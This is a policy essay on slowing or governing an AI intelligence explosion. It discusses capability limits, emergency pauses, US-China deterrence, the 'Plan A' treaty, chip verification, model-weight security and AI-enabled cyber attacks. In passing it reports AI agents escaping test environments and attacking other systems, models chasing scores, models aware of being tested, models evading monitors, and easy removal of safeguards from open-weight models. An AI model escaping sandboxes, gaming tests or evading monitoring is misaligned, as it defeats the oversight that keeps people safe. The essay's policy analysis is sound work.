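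In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models on a set of internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and stay below that level of capability until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not proposed a number or a date for the first limit.

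Companies already track this measure, and it has remained informative while many benchmarks became too easy. It applies no matter how much of the research AI does. Developers can also watch it fall during pretraining, before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do.

Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. His main objection was that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

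| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was considerably more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so a perplexity limit would have missed most of the company's progress in that time. A limit on training compute could fail similarly. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap at that level would not have affected them.

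Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it was, and could, for example, change how the model splits text into tokens. If a passage of 100 tokens has an average log-perplexity of 0.70, the total is 70. Splitting the same passage into 80 longer tokens raises the average to 0.875, even if the model predicts the passage equally well. Regulators could prevent this trick by dividing the total by the number of characters, but each company would still have to run its model on the same test data.

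It would be harder to stop companies from shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks a perplexity limit would encourage this shift, and that badly designed training tasks could then teach models to chase scores or pursue goals nobody intended. Anthropic's models with more pretraining have scored slightly better on its automated alignment tests (2.67 for Fable 5.2 and 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, where lower is better). But the more capable models are also more aware of being tested, so these scores are weak evidence that large pretraining runs are safe.

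Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity ignores progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. He added that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that minimum, a small improvement could mean a large jump in ability, so equal steps between limits would become more dangerous over time.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. His figures show that perplexity would be a poor limit on its own, but it might still work as one of several triggers. OpenAI proposes using it with other evaluations but has not said which result would count if the tests disagreed.

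### Pausing work in data centres

Limits on models would not help much in an emergency that had already begun. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments work with AI companies and data-centre operators on ways to pause specific research workloads. An operator could then pause a group of research agents that had begun attacking other systems, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

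A targeted pause would be easier to justify than shutting down a whole data centre, which might also be running services for hospitals and businesses. But an operator can pause one kind of work only if it knows which machines are doing it. Companies would have to label their workloads in advance, and inspectors would have to check the labels, because a company could disguise research agents as customer service. For security, Anthropic has begun requiring staff to use tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Keeping such work on separate machines would also make it easier to pause.

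The emergency plan should also specify who may restart the machines and on what evidence. Otherwise officials might hesitate to order a pause they didn't know how to end, and the company would press them to end it before anyone understood the problem.

### Who could order a stop?

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Mowshowitz describes the bill as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Calvin complained that it would set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block development or deployment.

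The standard of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. If officials must prove that a catastrophe is imminent before they can intervene, development continues while they gather evidence. This rule would work badly in an intelligence explosion, because each improvement might look manageable until little time remained. Requiring companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before they proceed would instead delay development, perhaps over a danger that doesn't exist.

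Amodei's November proposals would shift some of the burden of proof to companies. Officials could halt a model for falling short of the safety standards for its level of capability, without having to show that disaster was close. A legislature could also combine speed with judicial control by letting a regulator order a stop that expires after a few weeks unless a court extends it.

The US government has already used a cruder power, export controls. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare called the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice. But Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said that President Trump would never support formal licensing and that the administration did not pick winners and losers. Mowshowitz replies in *AI #176 Part 2* that case-by-case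 decisions let the administration pick winners and losers on a whim.

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to limit AI development could let a government slow every company except one it favours. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait imposed on one company could erase its entire lead. Favouritism would be harder to hide if the thresholds were published and applied to every developer, each order came with written reasons, and companies could appeal quickly.

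The choice of measure can also favour some companies over others. A perplexity limit would restrict developers that depend on large pretraining runs more than those that depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, so if either recommends a measure, regulators should test it on both companies' models before adopting it.

### Slow down now, start earlier or keep going?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in public lectures in November 2026 that the world should probably slow AI development now. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and gave the lectures in a personal capacity. He thinks building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry something like a 50% risk of an AI takeover. He considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies, and thinks some of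 it falls within six to twelve months of the lectures. He argues that a slowdown now would give people time to develop the security, governance and risk management needed to slow development more sharply later.

Christiano's argument assumes that the danger is close, that good ways to slow AI development will take longer to build than the warning period lasts, and that people will use the extra time to build them. He acknowledges that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases supports a particular probability. The case for slowing would hold even if the probability were much lower than he estimates, but it would be weak if companies used the delay to prepare larger training runs.

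In their 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse considered almost the opposite approach, which is to start the acceleration earlier. They suggested that this might spread it over a longer period and make its peak less extreme. Software can improve only so far before limited compute holds it back, so progress made before AI takes over the research leaves less room for an explosion afterwards. In a worked example where software has room for ten more doublings, making all ten after full automation would speed up progress about 15-fold. If people made five of them first, the remaining five would speed it up only about fourfold. An earlier start would also give governments longer to use good AI advice before the most difficult period.

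This works only if the limit on software is fairly close. If there is room for 30 doublings, using up five early barely lowers the peak but still brings the danger forward. The approach also assumes that governments and companies can cope with an early acceleration, which was easier to believe in March 2025. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement has doubled, and many of the safeguards that would make an early start useful still don't exist.

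Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would lead to more deaths and let rivals take the lead. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, for example, raises the question of how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if AI would otherwise have prevented all of those deaths, the pause would lead to 15 million deaths, or about 0.2% of the world's population. A pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average. Delayed cures are a good argument against a pause only if the extinction risk is very small or the pause would do little to reduce it.

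Rivals are one reason a pause might do little. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and an 18-month pause by the United States alone would use up all of it. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, particularly when judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

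Amodei believes that delaying critical levels of AI capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment. If his estimate of the United States' lead is right, the country could not safely take that much time alone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would try to widen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft. He would also seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including a limit on how fast AI improves itself. He compares this with the treaties that limited nuclear missiles and considers it barely possible.

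## What could rival countries agree in advance?

Rival countries could go to war because they expect an intelligence explosion, even before one happens. Suppose China's leaders believed that the United States would soon have AI capable of disarming them. Sabotage or even an attack might look safer to them than waiting until they could no longer protect themselves. American leaders who saw this coming would have a reason to hide their progress, which would alarm Beijing further. War could break out even if neither side wanted it and both were wrong about the technology.

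Once a country had won the race to transformative AI, nobody could force it to keep a promise not to abuse its advantage, or to honor other bargains made before the winner was known. An agreement therefore has to give each country a reason to comply while the race is still close, and a way to check whether the other is complying.

### When shared danger makes cooperation possible

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the first, their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whether or not its rival does the same, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, each of which makes the rivalry more unstable.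 Cooperation becomes possible when the games include dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI.

A simpler RAND model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), shows why shared danger has this effect. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops it carefully or races, putting less effort into safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one races, the careful country's chance of winning is x, which is below half. If at least one races, each country loses c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

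Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. The formulas in the model then give a country these average payoffs:

| Its own choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Race | Careful | 66 | 46 |
| Careful | Race | 34 | 14 |
| Race | Race | 50 | 30 |

When the shared cost c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. When c is 30, a country with a careful rival would lose 14 by racing, so neither has a reason to break a deal that the other is keeping. Careful development is stable if c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain from racing against a careful rival before counting the catastrophe, which is 16 in this example.

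Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, because the danger then exists anyway. A country therefore needs some confidence that its rival will be careful before it slows down itself. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 30, being careful is the better choice only if the country is at least 53% sure that its rival will be careful too (16 divided by 30). If the harm is set at 100, 16% is enough. In the first case, inspections could persuade a country to be careful where fear of catastrophe alone might not.

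Whether cheating is worthwhile also depends on how quickly a rival can catch it. Abraham and colleagues also model repeated rounds, in which a country can respond to cheating by racing. With the lower cost of 10, and ignoring any benefits from AI before AGI arrives, a country that cheats gets 66 if AGI arrives before its rival responds and 50 otherwise. Cooperation gives it 60, so cheating is better only if the chance of AGI arriving first is above 62.5%. An intelligence explosion would raise that chance because AI would advance further before the rival could catch the cheating.

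In this model, both governments see the same risks and know that they agree about them. That is far from true today, as Trump's rejection of a slowdown suggests. The model also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer did add danger, a government would have less reason to race when its rival does.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Some proposals would use threats to prevent a race. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They might begin by secretly degrading a training run and, if that failed, attack data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. To keep the threats from leading to war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres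 far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is a prediction that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China would resort to sabotage and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The second is a recommendation that the two countries advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage. The distinction matters because China might well threaten sabotage even if the threat made no one safer.

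In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts both claims. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe. Intelligence on a rival's progress would probably be too poor to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country might also build superintelligence first and use it to block the strike. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which worked because neither side could disarm the other by attacking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to do so.

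These are strong objections to bombing data centres but weaker ones to covert sabotage, which needs to hit far fewer targets. The problem with covert sabotage is that a developer whose training run fails may not know whether a rival interfered or its own engineers made a mistake, and in a crisis it might assume sabotage.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Under this plan, which he calls "resilient equilibrium", each would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development and harden its society against AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute dominance. That expectation is least likely to hold in an intelligence explosion. Mazarr acknowledges that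 a single sharp threshold could change the calculation, though he thinks his measures would still absorb some of the shock.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) gives similar advice without assuming that anyone can control the pace of AI development. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that rivals would expect to gain little by attacking. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or to slow it. In a RAND (2026) podcast, Mueller compares this with the change in nuclear strategy between the 1950s, when each superpower feared a surprise attack, and the late 1960s, when both had weapons that could survive one. Leaders could then take longer to decide in a crisis because a mistake was less likely to be fatal.

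A country can start on resilience without its rival's consent, which makes it more practical than a treaty. But some resilience measures can make a later treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are. If a government hid and dispersed parts of its AI industry, as Mazarr suggests, it would later have to persuade its rival that it had declared every data centre. Stronger cyber defences, backup power and spare equipment don't create this problem, so they are better places to begin.

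### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a treaty is *AI 2040*, better known as "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes a scenario that the project recommends rather than one it forecasts. In it, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the new president makes a deal with China in 2029. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than in the project's default scenario.

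Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes its first steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, whose electricity use makes them hard to hide. By the plan's estimate, this would find 98.5% of chips. Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres that the other can inspect.

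*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the world temporarily stops training new models while governments negotiate, although people can keep using existing ones. Training resumes under "total research transparency", which requires frontier developers to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. They don't publish the model weights, because a secret project could use them to start its own intelligence explosion. Each country still regulates its own companies, but other countries can see what those companies are doing and object. People hand control to AI only at the end, once they are confident that it is aligned.

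The enforcement mechanism is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move in, and China would destroy its chips before those forces could capture them. The United States would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia. In the version Tom Davidson describes in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, American chips also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running.

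An earlier draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would hold back superintelligence until people could develop it safely. It concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead and that inspections might leak secrets, but considers a race worse. Plan A is sympathetic but doubts that such a ban would last. The START nuclear treaties, for example, held for about three decades before the last one expired in 2026. Hidden chips are another reason not to wait indefinitely. If China hid 1.5% of its chips, they would need about 15 months to do what its declared chips could do in a week. Plan A estimates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, but *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects.

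### Would the deal hold?

Plan A says much more about detecting a dangerous project than about how the American and Chinese governments would decide what to ban. In one episode, American regulators want to forbid a Chinese company's method for letting AI keep learning after release. Chinese regulators disagree, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they reach an agreement. A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that no government would let a rival cripple its economy without first agreeing on a way to settle disputes. Experts might disagree about whether an AI is dangerous, whereas a nuclear launch can be detected by radar. A government could also destroy its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to safety, perhaps because it depended less on AI than its rival did.

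One of the plan's defenders replied that even an unstructured arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited better proposals. That is a fair defence of greater transparency but a poor one of mutual destruction, because the plan would give both countries a new weapon before anyone had settled when they could use it.

Davidson identifies another danger in Plan A, under which countries would keep building data centres while holding back some software techniques. If the deal failed, a country could quickly apply everything it had been forbidden to use, on far more chips than exist today. If limited compute would have prevented an explosion without the deal, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. This objection matters much less to someone who already expects a fast and probably fatal explosion. Everyone else has good reason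 to want proof that the destruction mechanism works before allowing the new data centres.

The two countries would also have to agree on who gains. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China but make the deal hard to accept in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. China might also decide that it doesn't need a deal, since it already leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects that China has a long record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. Plan A tries to deal with this by assuming that both sides will cheat if they can, but better inspection can't give either country a reason to accept terms it doesn't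 want.

One domestic objection to the plan is the loss of privacy, because the inspection system would let governments read much of what people ask AI to do. The plan would cap fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, one-millionth of the 100 billion for use without such privacy. The plan's defender replied that it could still work with a much larger private share. If so, legislators should demand that share at the start, because a government that already had access would be reluctant to give it up.

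In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz does not endorse the plan and says anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose it. He quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks the plan is unlikely to happen but expects verification and transparency to be valuable even if countries adopt little else. Those are the parts governments could begin now.

### How each side could check

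States may refuse to sign an agreement without verification, which means ways to check that the other parties are keeping it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) assesses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks for work that uses thousands of advanced chips. Three rely on people, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and one on security features inside the chips.

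The layers of verification that rely on people need the least new technology. Whistleblowers can report violations, inspectors can question staff, and intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites. But an engineer in an authoritarian country may be too frightened to talk, and an inspector visiting a data centre can't tell what its chips are computing.

Attached devices could fill that gap. If a company says that a data centre is only answering customers' questions, a device could record random samples of the data passing between the centre's chips. A computer that both countries trust could then repeat the declared work to see whether the results match. Checking a small sample can be enough because training involves so many steps. If inspectors checked 1% of jobs at random and a secret training run needed 500 of them, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99^500, or over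 99%. Other sensors could measure power use, which is harder to fake than a written log. The equipment would have to show whether the company was complying without revealing its methods or its customers' data.

Security features inside chips could go further, for example by recording a chip's work in a form that its owner can't alter. Designers would have to build the strongest versions into new chips, so older chips without them would remain in use for years. An owner with a laboratory might also be able to tamper with the features.

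Using several layers makes cheating much harder. If each of the six layers had only a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, together they would catch it about 98% of the time. But a government that could deceive inspectors might also be able to silence whistleblowers, so the true figure would be lower.

All these methods work better on known chips than on hidden ones. Governments already have sales records, export licences and satellite images to help find hidden chips, but they have no joint register. Better algorithms will gradually make smaller hidden clusters more dangerous. Ordinary devices are a remote worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

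Many of the devices needed for monitoring either don't exist or haven't been tested against a determined attacker. Alexander estimates that developing Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years. For a deal in 2029, work would therefore have to start by 2027 or 2028, or earlier to allow for delays, installation and each country's testing of the other's equipment. If governments waited for an intelligence explosion to begin, they could agree on limits but have no way to check compliance until it was well advanced.

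The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Plan A's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Research and prototypes would presumably cost less, and paying for them doesn't commit anyone to a treaty. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that national AI institutes develop verification technology together.

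### Hotlines, incident reports and shared warning signs

Smaller steps could reduce the risk of a misunderstanding without settling who leads. One is a hotline between the offices that handle AI emergencies. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face last summer. Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. American officials could have called to explain the incident within hours, particularly if the two governments had already agreed on what records to share as evidence. Regular reports of serious incidents would also show each side what an accident looks like.

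Rival countries could also agree on warning signs, such as a jump in the share of research done by AI or a model that evades its monitors in tests. If both sides used the same definitions, neither could invent a threshold during a crisis to justify what it already wanted. At first, a warning sign could trigger a meeting of experts within 48 hours rather than limits.

The United States and China have an opportunity to negotiate such agreements because their May 2026 summit produced plans for government talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing formally announced the talks but Washington had not issued a matching statement. Asia Society adds that neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI, so each would first have to decide who should attend the talks and who should take calls from the other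 side. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution have laid some of the groundwork by holding 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 and publishing reports on AI terminology.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the official talks to a modest exchange of technical practices on subjects such as cybersecurity and weapons misuse. The talks would exclude export controls and anything resembling arms control. IFP wants the same talks to prepare verification measures. Talks with the narrower agenda are more likely to survive a trade dispute, and each country could meanwhile fund its own verification research. But if the talks never covered verification, the two countries could end up with verification equipment that neither trusted.

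Wider international promises are still weak. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no shared limit on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, so the alerts would not reach the two governments most likely to misread an incident.

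Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The request is not binding, and governments would still have to decide what the overseers could inspect and what would happen to a country that refused them entry.

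## Which security and defence measures take longest to build?

A treaty between the United States and China would not stop a terrorist group from downloading a capable model, even if both countries complied. Protection against such groups has to come from better defences, and AI will not speed up every part of building them. In January 2020, the American company Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved at most two days. Most of the remaining time went to trials and manufacturing, which the virus did not need in order to spread.

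Chan and colleagues warn that defence can fall behind wherever it depends more on physical work than attack does. The slowest measures to build therefore tend to be those that require people to manufacture, install or replace something in many places.

### How long defenders have

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a few expensive models whose developers control who uses them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the time before the capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use this time to prepare because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to prepare in this way, because controlling the spread of AI gets harder as more developers can build it.

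Toner doubts that governments could permanently stop a capability from spreading. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls had the advantage of a scarce material to track, yet the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that they have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

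The best available measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading closed ones. For cyber attacks, the lag is about half a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives similar figures from AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested slightly older models. Those open-weight models were four months behind on short tasks and about seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

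The lag looks shorter on general ability. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's calculation that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind proprietary models. Most major open-weight models since 2024 had been two to six months behind when they came out.

These figures slightly overstate how quickly ordinary criminals catch up. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that the weights of Kimi K3, a leading open model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. But an attacker can rent chips, and a model's built-in refusals offer little protection once its weights are public. Steph Guerra and her team tested several open-weight models for RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) and found that removing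 the safeguards was trivial and cheap.

Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. Developers can wait before releasing the weights of a dangerous model, and evaluators can forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices. If evaluators predicted a hacking ability six months before it appeared, and open models took another six months to match it, defenders would have a year to prepare.

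An intelligence explosion would make that year much harder to use. Suppose the leading companies' research suddenly ran ten times as fast, and open-model developers achieved the same speed-up six months later. Defenders would still have about six months between a capability's first appearance and its spread. But the leaders would make five years' progress in those six months, so defenders would face many new threats at once. Toner herself is pessimistic about society's chances if several arrive together within a few years.

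### Protecting model weights

If someone steals a frontier model's weights, the buffer ends at once. The thief can remove the safeguards and run the model without the developer's knowledge, and a rival state could use it to automate its own AI research. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should withstand.

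| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable agencies |

A company can reach the lower security levels mainly through good commercial practice. The top levels require it to keep very few copies of the weights, give very few people access to them, and do sensitive work on isolated networks. They also require hardware that protects the weights while the model is running, and physical limits on how much data can leave the building.

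The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are so large. A thief could copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in about three and a half hours at a gigabit a second, but would need 144 days at a megabit a second, which gives guards time to notice. Such limits suit internal research models better than public services. If OpenAI used its full capacity of about 10 trillion tokens a day to answer customers, it would send out roughly 40 terabytes of text daily, enough to hide many copies of the weights.

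Level 5 security is one of the slowest measures to build, even though it involves only a handful of companies. Nobody can add it to a working data centre in a few weeks, because engineers have to design and test the hardware, suppliers have to make it without letting spies tamper with it, and the company has to vet staff and move its research onto isolated machines. RAND concluded in 2024 that companies could not reach level 5 without new technology and help from national security agencies. Its main drawback may be slower research, which gives a company a reason not to adopt it unless its competitors do too.

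Public evidence suggests that developers are still well short of level 5, the top security level. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger protections, including limits on outgoing data, but it designed them mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of test environments that were supposed to isolate them. The company does not keep its model weights in those environments, but level 5 depends on the same kind of isolation. Anthropic's chief executive also delayed the company's next training run partly to improve security, which implied that its existing protections were not good enough for the next model.

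Securing a model's weights would not protect the ideas used to train it. A description of a better training method might fit on a single page, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop it from leaking, and an employee could remember it. A country that relied on secure weights to preserve its lead could lose much of that lead if one employee described such a method to a rival.

Tight security also makes outside scrutiny harder. Every auditor with access to a model is another person a spy could bribe or hack, and a company can use that risk as an excuse to exclude auditors it dislikes. Restricting access also leaves fewer potential whistleblowers, which would help anyone trying to use a model to seize power. The best compromise is probably to have vetted evaluators test the model inside the secure site and leave with their findings but not the weights. The company would need to build this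 in from the start, because background checks can take months and a network designed to keep everyone out may have no safe way to give evaluators access.

### Fixing software faster than attackers can exploit it

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use the adaptation buffer deliberately. It held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The concern was reasonable, because AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

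Anthropic's Glasswing programme found flaws much faster than people fixed them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If all 217 fixes came in the seven months after the programme began, clearing the rest at the same rate would take about 13 years. The ledger may miss some repairs, and the rate could rise, but clearing the backlog in six or seven months would require a more than twentyfold increase.

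Finding people who know each program well enough to repair it without breaking something else is probably harder than finding the money. If each repair took 20 hours at $100 an hour, fixing all 4,866 flaws would cost about $10 million and occupy roughly 50 people for a year. AI can draft the repairs, but a maintainer still has to check them, and many maintainers are volunteers.

A security fix can put users at risk until they install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital or a water company may run old equipment that it can't update without interrupting its service, or that the manufacturer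 no longer supports. Replacing such equipment takes longer than any other measure in cyber defence.

With a lag of six to seven months, open models should have matched April's closed models in October or November. So many critical flaws were disclosed in late October that people began calling it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, though he took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

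On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The timing fits the measured lag, although the attackers who bought resold access did not have to wait for open models.

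The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. That is encouraging, because governments already know what to ask for. Toner suggests a large programme to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure, incentives to build the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and plans for recovering from a major attack. Help for small operators probably needs to start first. A large bank can hire a security team this month, but a rural water company may need outside engineers, new equipment and a budget that its council approves once a year.

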